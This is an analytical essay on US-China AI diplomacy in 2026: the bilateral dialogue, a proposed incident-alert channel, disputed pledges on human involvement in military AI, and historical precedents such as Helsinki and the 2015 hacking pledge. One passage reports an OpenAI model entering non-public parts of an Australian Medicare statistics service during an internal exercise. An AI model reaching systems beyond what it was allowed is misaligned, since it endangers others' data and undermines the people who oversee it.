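| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |

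The two versions are too similar for each government to have written its own from memory, so officials must have negotiated the wording and let each side choose the name. This is a clear improvement on the Geneva talks, after which the two governments published separate descriptions of their conversation.

The name could still cause confusion. "Superintelligence" ordinarily means an AI far more capable than people. Someone who read the American text that way might expect the channel to cover only such systems, even though most accidents in the near future will involve commercial models.

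China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). On the US side, by contrast, Bessent spoke in November mostly of guarding against risks and misunderstandings.

### What the incident channel would need

The channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on. To use it, they would have to decide who staffs it, which incidents call for an alert, and what a government does when it receives one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear what would trigger a notification or what it would contain. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still answered none of the three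 questions.

The governments may have settled some of this privately. They could reasonably keep duty officers' names secret, but a reporting threshold is harder to hide because AI companies are likely to notice an incident first and need to know what to report.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare programme. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had seen records tied to individual patients. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion coming from an American company, and only OpenAI could have told them quickly that it was an accident. OpenAI would have had to alert an American official, who would then have had to alert a Chinese official who understood the warning and could reach the people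 deciding how to respond. Passing on a warning this way requires staff on duty at all hours and a reporting rule for companies in each country.

An incident warning also requires somebody to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though a telephone line existed. At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported, but neither has explained how that work would connect with the AI channel.

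The Medicare intrusion apparently did little harm, and a government that had to report every such case would constantly be admitting its companies' mistakes to a rival. A high threshold for reporting would avoid this, but an event could then look like an attack for days without triggering an official alert. Reporting an incident can also reveal what a model can do or how weak a company's security is.

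Deciding how to respond to a warning is perhaps the hardest part. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

The usefulness of incident alerts depends on whether the sender notices accidents and reports them honestly. Suppose a country suffers 100 intrusions by AI systems based in the other country, of which 50 are accidents and 50 are attacks. The other government notices 30 of the accidents and sends an alert for each. It also sends 10 false alerts to pass off attacks as accidents.

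- Of the 40 intrusions with an alert, 30 are accidents, so an alert raises the chance of an accident from 50% to 75%.
- Of the 60 intrusions without one, only 20 are accidents, so silence lowers the chance to 33%.

The channel helps when an alert arrives, but it makes the 20 unnoticed accidents more dangerous, because the receiver now has a reason to treat silence as a sign of guilt. If the sender stopped sending false alerts, every alert would be genuine, but silence would be an even stronger sign of guilt, because only 20 of the 70 unreported intrusions, or 29%, would be accidents. The best remedies are for each government to get better at detecting its own companies' accidents, and for the receiver to promise to call and ask before it retaliates.

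The two governments could begin with an easier step, such as the limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information suggested by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes. Chan warned that distrust could get in the way of even these exchanges.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent said he hoped to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would have gone well beyond an exchange of views on risks and benefits. But it was an American expectation, and EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary didn't list those subjects.

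After the meeting, Bessent also announced the agreement about military decisions. According to AsiaOne, he described it in three ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

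The three versions would set different rules. Many warships carry defensive guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. The first version would require a human to take part in each of those decisions. The second would probably not restrict the guns, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major action. Under the third, a commander could launch an operation and then let drones choose all their own targets. Bessent's television remarks are the only detailed account of the agreement, since no text has been published, but it would be unfair to read them like a treaty.

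"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets without reading it is involved but has little control. The Shenzhen understanding would set a lower standard for human participation than the Lima pledge, though it would cover much more military activity.

The official Chinese account differs more. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an English report from Xinhua, presents the call for human control only as Xi's own view. It doesn't mention military AI, although it does record a joint decision to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Trump's only remark about AI in the report is a call for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

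There are several possible explanations. Xi may have made his general remark about human control, and the Americans may have taken it to include weapons. China may have agreed to the military point but preferred not to publish it. Or Bessent may have exaggerated a friendly conversation. China published the Lima pledge, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. Bessent had also announced a "protocol" in May that China never confirmed. No joint text has appeared. The safest conclusion is that both presidents spoke in favour of human control, and that China has not publicly accepted the military pledge as Bessent described it.

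It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue's November session took place. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes. Neither Xiong's report of the presidents' meeting two days later nor the AsiaOne report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. If there was a separate session, its results are not publicly known. Udinmwen, writing on 28 November, gave no further details of the military pledge and noted that the United States was strengthening its restrictions on Chinese companies.

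### Whether the pledges became more precise

Geneva scores 0 for obligation, precision and delegation. Lima scores 1 for obligation, because the presidents affirmed something that both countries need to do, and 1 for precision. The September understanding also scores 1 for both. Its precision is close to 2 because it set a date for the dialogue, but it set none for the channel. Bessent's version of Shenzhen scores 1 for both, while the Chinese version scores 0 for both because it records no commitment. Delegation is 0 in every case because no outside body is responsible for interpreting or checking the pledges.

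These scores rise once, after Geneva, and then stay flat. They don't reflect some progress between May and September 2026, when the two countries went from agreeing to talk to holding a first session, choosing a month for the next one and planning an incident channel. An early building block should lead to this kind of progress, and it took only four months.

The Americans announced a pledge on a new subject rather than taking the next step on the channel, which would have been to publish a threshold for it or name the offices responsible. The two pledges seem to form a sequence, from nuclear weapons in Lima to military operations in general in Shenzhen, and together they cover roughly what the press had predicted in 2023. But the Shenzhen pledge is vaguer and has less support from the Chinese side.

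The Lima pledge also shows how easily a pledge can go without follow-up. The September passages on AI don't mention nuclear weapons, and neither government has published a definition of "human control" or a list of the systems it covers. A restatement by Trump would still have had some value, because it would have shown that the pledge had outlasted Biden's presidency. Bessent's wording arguably includes nuclear weapons, since using them would be a major military action, but he didn't mention the earlier pledge in the interview.

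### Rivalry in the same week

The strongest reasons for doubt come from the two governments' conduct at the time, and most of the public evidence is about the United States. On 9 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Straits Times reported that when he and Xi agreed on the alert system, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

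On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent defended the restrictions in the interview where he announced the military pledge. He said a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using for cyberattacks.

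None of this breaks a pledge, because the bilateral texts don't mention chips or call for either country to slow down. Bessent argued that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in principle he is right. Two countries can compete to build the best AI while both preferring that no machine starts a war between them. Trump's reluctance about guardrails is more damaging. A working incident channel needs companies to report accidents to their government, which is itself a small guardrail. An administration that avoids new duties for AI companies may find it hard to supply the channel with information.

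### Promises without inspectors

Neither government has described a way to check whether the other keeps humans involved. Verification would be unusually difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack depends on its software. A government could let inspectors watch an exercise with a human in charge and change the setting the next day. Logs of who approved each attack might help, but they would reveal how an army fights, and the army could alter them.

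A common argument is that a pledge can hold without inspectors if keeping it serves both sides. Whether it does depends on which decision the pledge covers. For the launch of nuclear weapons, each government probably wants a human in charge whatever its rival does, because a false alarm could destroy its own country. This shared interest should make the Lima pledge quite stable, but it also explains why the pledge changed little.

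By contrast, a navy will want automatic missile defences even if its rival promises not to use them, because a ship that waits for a person to decide whether to fire may sink. A pledge covering such weapons would fail without verification and might fail even with it.

Some decisions fall between these extremes, such as whether a fleet of drones may attack ships during a crisis without human approval. A government might prefer to keep a person in charge of the drones, but only if it believed its rival was doing the same, since the slower side could lose the first hour of a battle. A pledge between honest governments could provide that assurance even without inspectors, but both would have to know they had promised the same thing. The two public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not show that they did, though the presidents may have been clearer in private.

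Incident warnings depend less on verification than the military pledge does, at least for accidents. If a company in one country accidentally disrupts the other country's power grid, its government gains by explaining quickly, because the other government may otherwise retaliate. The government that receives the warning can also check part of the explanation against data from its own computers. The warning channel is therefore more likely than the military pledge to succeed early, provided that the two governments agree on how to use it.

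Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the two governments published a threshold for using the incident channel, or included the same sentence about military AI in both readouts, that would be more precise than anything they have agreed on AI so far.

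## What became of earlier declarations between rivals

The oldest AI text that both countries have endorsed dates from 2019, which is too recent to show what usually becomes of such texts. Rivals have made similar promises in other fields since at least the 1920s, and those have had decades to become binding or lose their influence.

Nobody knows how often non-binding declarations between rivals lead to firmer rules, because people mostly remember the ones that did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals issued 100 declarations and 10 led to firmer rules. If historians write about 8 of those 10 and only 4 of the other 90, their readers will know of 12 declarations and think two thirds succeed, when the true rate is 10%. A real estimate would require a full list of declarations, forgotten ones included, and there doesn't seem to be one. Famous cases can still show how a declaration leads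 to firmer rules and what can prevent it.

### Outer space, 1963 to 1967

The space historian John Logsdon recounts that in September 1961 President Kennedy proposed to the UN General Assembly that countries reserve space for peaceful use and keep weapons of mass destruction out of it. The next year, an American nuclear test high above the Pacific damaged several satellites, and the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war.

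In October 1963 the UN General Assembly welcomed American and Soviet statements that neither country intended to put nuclear weapons in orbit (*Question of general and complete disarmament*, 1963). On 13 December it adopted, without a vote, the broader *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963). Under these principles, every country may explore space, no country may claim any part of it as territory, and a state that launches an object is liable for any damage the object causes.

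The 1963 declaration is the clearest case of a link between a non-binding text between rivals and a treaty. *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (Dembling, 1997) reports that negotiators announced agreement on a binding treaty on 8 December 1966, almost exactly three years after the declaration. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none. Its drafters reused much of the declaration's wording and cited both 1963 resolutions in the preamble (United Nations, *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty*, 1967).

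It is less clear that the declaration caused the treaty. *LBJ's Space Race*, published in The Space Review, argues that President Johnson publicly supported the race to the Moon while privately looking for a way to end it, because the Vietnam War was taking more and more money. If so, Johnson would have wanted a treaty even without the declaration, although having an agreed draft must have saved time.

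The treaty also required little of either side. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to control than a missile in a silo, so neither military badly wanted one. The Soviet Union did develop a missile whose warhead would travel partway around the Earth in orbit, but the American government decided in 1967 that this didn't break the treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit. In the terms used by Downs and his co-authors, the ban on orbital weapons was binding but shallow. It may still have been useful, since each side might have built such weapons if it had expected the other to.

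Space law also offers a complete list of declarations, which avoids selective memory. According to UNOOSA, the UN's space office, the UN has overseen five General Assembly resolutions that set out principles for space. Only the 1963 declaration, the best-known success, became a treaty. The United States voted against the 1982 principles on television broadcasting by satellite, which are still only a resolution 44 years later. Five is a tiny sample, and governments may never have wanted treaties on the other four subjects.

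### Helsinki and the people who quoted it

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975: the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other European country. The Soviet government mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders. In return it accepted passages on human rights, which were hard to reconcile with a promise not to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. In a review of *The Helsinki Effect*, LeBlanc (2002) points out that most people at the time assumed non-interference would prevail if the two principles conflicted.

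In the book under review, *The Helsinki Effect*, Thomas (2001) argues instead that the Final Act's human rights passages contributed directly to the end of communism in Eastern Europe, because they gave opposition groups a common platform. Soviet newspapers had printed the whole text, so citizens could read what their government had promised. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents formed a group in Moscow to record violations, and in January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Final Act in their manifesto, Charter 77. The signatories had also agreed to hold review meetings, which began in Belgrade later that year and gave Western diplomats a regular occasion to raise the dissidents' reports.

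For several years the main result was that the dissidents went to prison. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977, and by 1982 they had jailed or exiled so many members of the Moscow group that it disbanded. Sceptics can also explain the end of communism without Helsinki. The Soviet economy was failing, Poland's Solidarity movement grew out of strikes over prices and pay, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to send troops to save allied governments.

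Albania was the only communist country in Europe that refused to take part in Helsinki, so it provides a rough check on the agreement's effects. Its communist rulers also lost power, in 1992, though Helsinki might have affected them indirectly, because their neighbours' governments fell first. Thomas's claim that the text helped dissidents organise is therefore easier to accept than the claim that it helped bring down communism.

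The Final Act's military passages attract less attention but are a better example of commitments hardening over time. In 1975 the signatories agreed to announce any military exercise involving more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. In Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days, and allowed inspections that the host country could not refuse. The Stockholm document was far more precise than the Helsinki one, and other states could check whether a government was complying, though it was still not legally binding. A binding treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe followed in 1990.

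The military promises gained inspections after 11 years and led to a treaty after 15. The breakthrough came when Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet territory, which earlier Soviet leaders had resisted. As with the ozone convention, negotiators were already meeting and had specific commitments to tighten when positions changed, though the original text didn't cause that change.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

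The closest precedent for the AI pledges involves the same two countries. On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. The promise did not cover spying for military or political reasons.

At first the pledge seemed a great success. In June 2016, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word, according to security executives and government advisers. The main evidence came from the American security company FireEye, which had tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China or worked in the Chinese state's interests. The company recorded 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report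 says* (2016) reports that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

But FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the fall to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and describes the pledge as only one point in a series of changes that had been under way for years. It also reports a further drop just before Xi's visit to Washington, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassment during the trip.

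Several other causes fit the dates better:

- **American pressure.** In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, the first such charges against officials of a foreign government. In the weeks before the 2015 visit, American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions.
- **Publicity.** From early 2013, security companies published detailed reports on Chinese hacking units.
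- **Xi's own reforms.** He was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain. An article in Lawfare argues that American exposure of the hackers helped him do this, which would make the episode closer to cooperation than to coercion.

In Fortune's *China's Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016), a FireEye analyst said these factors had worked together. Because they overlapped, the monthly counts can't be used to separate their effects, only to show that the pledge didn't start the decline.

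The decline was probably real. FireEye earned money by cleaning up after break-ins, and it soon cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because the jobs had become smaller and quicker, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. Its count may still exaggerate the fall, because the company could see only some victims' networks and would have missed hackers who became more careful. It described the remaining threat as lower in volume but more focused, and 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the pledge.

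It was also hard to tell what counted as a breach, because the pledge prohibited theft only if its purpose was commercial, and an investigator who finds stolen files usually can't tell who will use them. FireEye, for example, saw groups collecting information about navigation software, which could help either an army or a company.

The improvement didn't last. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese nationals with hacking technology companies on behalf of China's security ministry, and American officials said China had broken the pledge. China denied the accusations. By then, the twice-yearly ministerial talks the two countries had set up alongside the pledge had lapsed. The Trump administration replaced them with a new dialogue, which met in October 2017 but did not become a regular forum as relations worsened.

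The pledge spread in November 2015, when the G20 leaders, including Obama and Xi, endorsed the same principle. But more than ten years later it is no more precise, and no outside body checks whether anyone keeps it.

### A binding promise to give up war

The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 was a treaty rather than a declaration, so it shows what legal force adds when nobody enforces a promise. Its parties renounced war "as an instrument of national policy" but set up no court, sanctions or regular meetings. Germany, Italy and Japan were among the first 15 signatories. Japan invaded China in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. Carnegie Council's *Was the 1928 Paris Peace Pact really a failure?* (2018) notes that most people have since regarded the pact as a failure.

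In their 2017 book *The Internationalists*, the law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro tried to rehabilitate the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact. They calculate that one state conquered territory from another about every ten months between 1816 and 1928, but barely once every four years after 1945. They argue that the pact caused this decline by changing how other countries responded to conquest. The United States cited it when refusing to recognise Japan's gains in China, and prosecutors relied on it when they tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. In 1945, after 17 years and a world war, the UN Charter turned the pact's renunciation of war into a firmer rule, with a Security Council that could order action against an aggressor.

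Three scholars responded to the book in *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019). The political scientist John Mueller thinks that the First World War had already turned people in developed countries against war, and that the pact at most put an existing norm in writing. He suggests that the world would have turned out much the same without it. The historian Stephen Wertheim argues that the Americans who planned the UN drew more on the League of Nations, which dated from 1920, and on wartime alliances than on the pact. The historian Daniel Gorman accepts that the pact played some part, but only in a longer process, and thinks its ideas couldn't become established until the Second World War had destroyed the old order.

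Hathaway and Shapiro reply that it is hard to see why the law would have changed so quickly in the 1930s and 1940s if states had not outlawed war first. Officials did cite the pact, which supports their point about the legal arguments. Their conquest figures are less persuasive because they compare the years before 1928 with those after 1945, when the world also had nuclear weapons, American alliances and the UN. Gorman's account fits the dates best. The pact gave governments useful words for condemning aggression but did not stop those that wanted to conquer their neighbours.

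### Human rights treaties without enforcement

Statistical studies avoid some of the problems with famous cases because they include the failures. Most of the relevant studies cover human rights treaties, which are binding but, like the AI texts, have weak or no enforcement.

Hathaway had reached a much gloomier conclusion about these treaties 15 years before her book on the pact. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), she used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years to measure genocide, torture, unfair trials, limits on civil liberties and the share of men in parliament. She tested whether countries that had ratified the relevant treaty did better than expected, after accounting for factors such as wealth, democracy, war and the country's record the year before.

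She found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices. Of the ten tests she reports on worldwide treaties, eight showed no statistically significant relationship. In the other two, on genocide and torture, ratification was associated with worse practices, though each result depended on whether the model allowed for fixed differences between countries. In full democracies, however, ratification was associated with better practices.

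Hathaway warns that the treaties may not have made anything worse. Governments with bad records might be more eager to ratify, or observers might find more abuses in countries that have ratified. But she also offers an explanation that resembles Dimitrov's complaint about empty institutions. A government can express support for human rights by ratifying a treaty, and if other countries reward it for doing so without checking its conduct, it faces less pressure to change.

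Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found something similar for a different period and measure. They rated repression on a five-point scale in 153 countries from 1976 to 1999 and counted how many of six major UN treaties each country had ratified. Ratifying more treaties was associated with more repression, with an estimated effect of −0.069 per treaty (negative values mean worse treatment). The effect shrank to −0.034, too small to distinguish from chance, when they allowed for changes that affected all countries in the same year. The safest reading is that the treaties did not directly help.

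Countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations treated people better, and this held in every version of the model. On the main estimates, membership of very roughly 200 to 300 more organisations would offset the negative effect of one more treaty. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that governments ratify treaties for show but activists then use the treaties against them, which they call the "paradox of empty promises". They note that Thomas had made much the same argument about Helsinki. But the statistics can't prove it, because countries with many such organisations may also differ in ways the model didn't include.

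*Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2009), the most favourable of these studies, combines statistics with case studies and finds that ratification improves practices on average. Simmons thinks treaties work through domestic politics, by putting a subject on the national agenda, giving lawyers something to cite in court, and helping citizens to organise. In Israel, for example, a small rights group used the UN convention against torture to challenge interrogation methods before the Supreme Court.

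According to Simmons, treaties on sensitive political rights have their largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in stable democracies have less reason to organise because the law already protects most of their rights, and people in stable autocracies lack the means. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) report instead, in *Justice Lost!*, that treaties work best in democracies, including new ones, and where activists are strong, and may fail among the worst abusers.

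China is a stable autocracy, so both accounts imply that a treaty would have little effect there. They differ on the United States. Simmons's reason for expecting little change in stable democracies doesn't apply very well to AI, because American law doesn't yet cover most of what the AI texts describe. American campaigners could therefore have plenty of reason to use those texts.

### Treaties in general

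In 2022 the lawyer Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the statistical research on treaties of every kind. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They then pooled the results of the 82 better-quality studies.

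Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable benefit overall. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman. This weakens the case for relying on monitoring alone to make AI agreements effective. But averages can hide exceptions, and the ozone treaties and the Stockholm inspections are widely regarded as two of them.

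The researchers also compared effects at different stages of a treaty's life. Studies that measured change from signing found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification, and studies that measured it from the date the treaty became law found none. This is the reverse of what one would expect if treaties worked mainly through legal duty. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty changes what officials think is normal.

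That would be encouraging for declarations, which involve negotiation and public commitment but no legal duty. But governments may sign a treaty when they have already decided to change, in which case the improvement would appear around the signing whether or not the treaty contributed to it.

### What treaty studies can tell us about declarations

If, as these studies suggest, binding treaties without enforcement usually change little, then the AI declarations, which also lack legal force, should change even less. This is probably true of their direct effects on what governments do, but there are several reasons for caution.

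A government might accept demanding terms in a declaration that it would insist on weakening in a treaty, as the Stockholm document suggests. Declarations could then achieve more than weak treaties. So far, governments have not used this freedom in the AI texts, which are both non-binding and undemanding.

The human rights studies may be too pessimistic about AI, because the threat of retaliation can discourage countries from breaking promises about dangers that cross borders. Hathaway points out that a government that mistreats its own citizens doesn't directly harm other countries, so they have little reason to retaliate. An American AI system that disrupted a Chinese power grid would harm China directly and give it a reason to respond.

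In other ways they may be too optimistic. Simmons accepts that non-binding agreements can raise expectations as treaties do, citing Helsinki, but notes that citizens in some countries can enforce a treaty in court. Nobody can enforce the New Delhi Declaration against the American government in court.

These studies measure whether treaties change behaviour, so they don't show how often non-binding declarations lead to binding agreements. Simmons suggests that human rights law might have stopped at the non-binding Universal Declaration if the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had decided the matter alone. The great powers held back, while smaller countries and campaigners pushed for binding treaties. They would have less leverage over advanced AI, because most of the technology is in the United States and China, the two countries they would need to persuade.

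### Four conditions

The historical cases suggest four things that might help a declaration between rivals become a firmer commitment. Both sides need to fear the same outcome, and each needs to be able to see when the other breaks its word. It may also help if people inside each country use the text, and if governments meet regularly to review it.

| Case | Shared fear | Visible breach | Users at home | Regular review | Firmer rule |
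|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space, 1963 | Yes, of nuclear weapons in orbit | In part: launches, but not what they carried | Few | Yes, in a UN committee | Treaty text after 3 years |
| Helsinki, military passages, 1975 | Yes, of surprise attack | Yes, for large exercises | Few | Yes | Inspections after 11 years, treaty after 15 |
| Helsinki, human rights passages, 1975 | No | Yes | Yes, at great personal risk | Yes | Procedure for raising cases after 13 years |
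| Commercial hacking, 2015 | No, mainly an American complaint | In part, and often late | American companies and prosecutors | At first, then lapsed | None |
| Kellogg-Briand, 1928 | In some countries | Yes | Peace movements, mostly in democracies | No | UN Charter after 17 years and a world war |

This table supports only tentative conclusions, because the cases are few and famous, and anyone who picks conditions after learning the outcomes can make them fit. Still, some conditions look more important than others. Visible breaches were clearly not enough to make a declaration work, since Japan invaded China in full view of the world. Regular meetings were not enough either, since the UN forest forum has held them for 25 years with few results. Domestic users weren't necessary in the case of space, where the two governments carried out most of the activity.

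The military and human rights promises in the Helsinki text make the fairest comparison, because the same governments accepted both and discussed both at the same meetings. The governments added inspections to the military promises in 1986. They didn't add a procedure for formally questioning one another about human rights cases until January 1989, and the human rights promises never became a treaty of their own. The gap is small, but it is what one would expect if a shared fear strengthens promises more than dissidents quoting them does.

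### How AI compares today

The two governments share some fears about AI but not others. Both have said that humans should control the launch of nuclear weapons, and neither wants terrorists to use AI to build a biological weapon. But American officials also describe losing the AI race to China as a disaster in itself, and no joint text can address that fear, because China wants the outcome they fear. The space and Helsinki cases suggest that texts on accidents, terrorists and nuclear command are more likely to lead to firmer commitments than general declarations on trustworthy AI.

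The main weakness of AI pledges is that breaches are hard to detect. Satellites can spot a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing, and the pledges on human control are just as hard to check. The hacking pledge had the same problem, since investigators could find an intrusion but not prove its purpose.

The incident channel might be an exception. If an AI system from one country damaged something in the other, the victim would eventually know whether it had been warned, much as a government that held a large military exercise without announcing it was plainly in breach of the Helsinki rule. But the Helsinki rule worked because it specified that an exercise of 25,000 troops required 21 days' notice, which also gave later negotiators a threshold to lower. The AI channel does not yet have a published threshold that either side could break or tighten.

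Americans can quote the AI declarations against their government far more freely than Chinese citizens can, but the declarations contain few passages specific enough to be useful for this in either country. Orlov's group could name prisoners and point to the passage that their treatment violated, which would be difficult with any of the AI declarations.

Regular review is the condition that the AI agreements come closest to meeting. The UN's dialogue on AI is due to meet again in May 2027, and the American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold their own. But the AI meetings have mostly been for exchanging views, whereas the Helsinki meetings examined how far governments had kept specific promises. Bilateral talks can also lapse when the wider relationship deteriorates, as the talks on commercial hacking did within about two years. The current US-China dialogue on AI, which is tied to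 the trade negotiations, could lapse in the same way.
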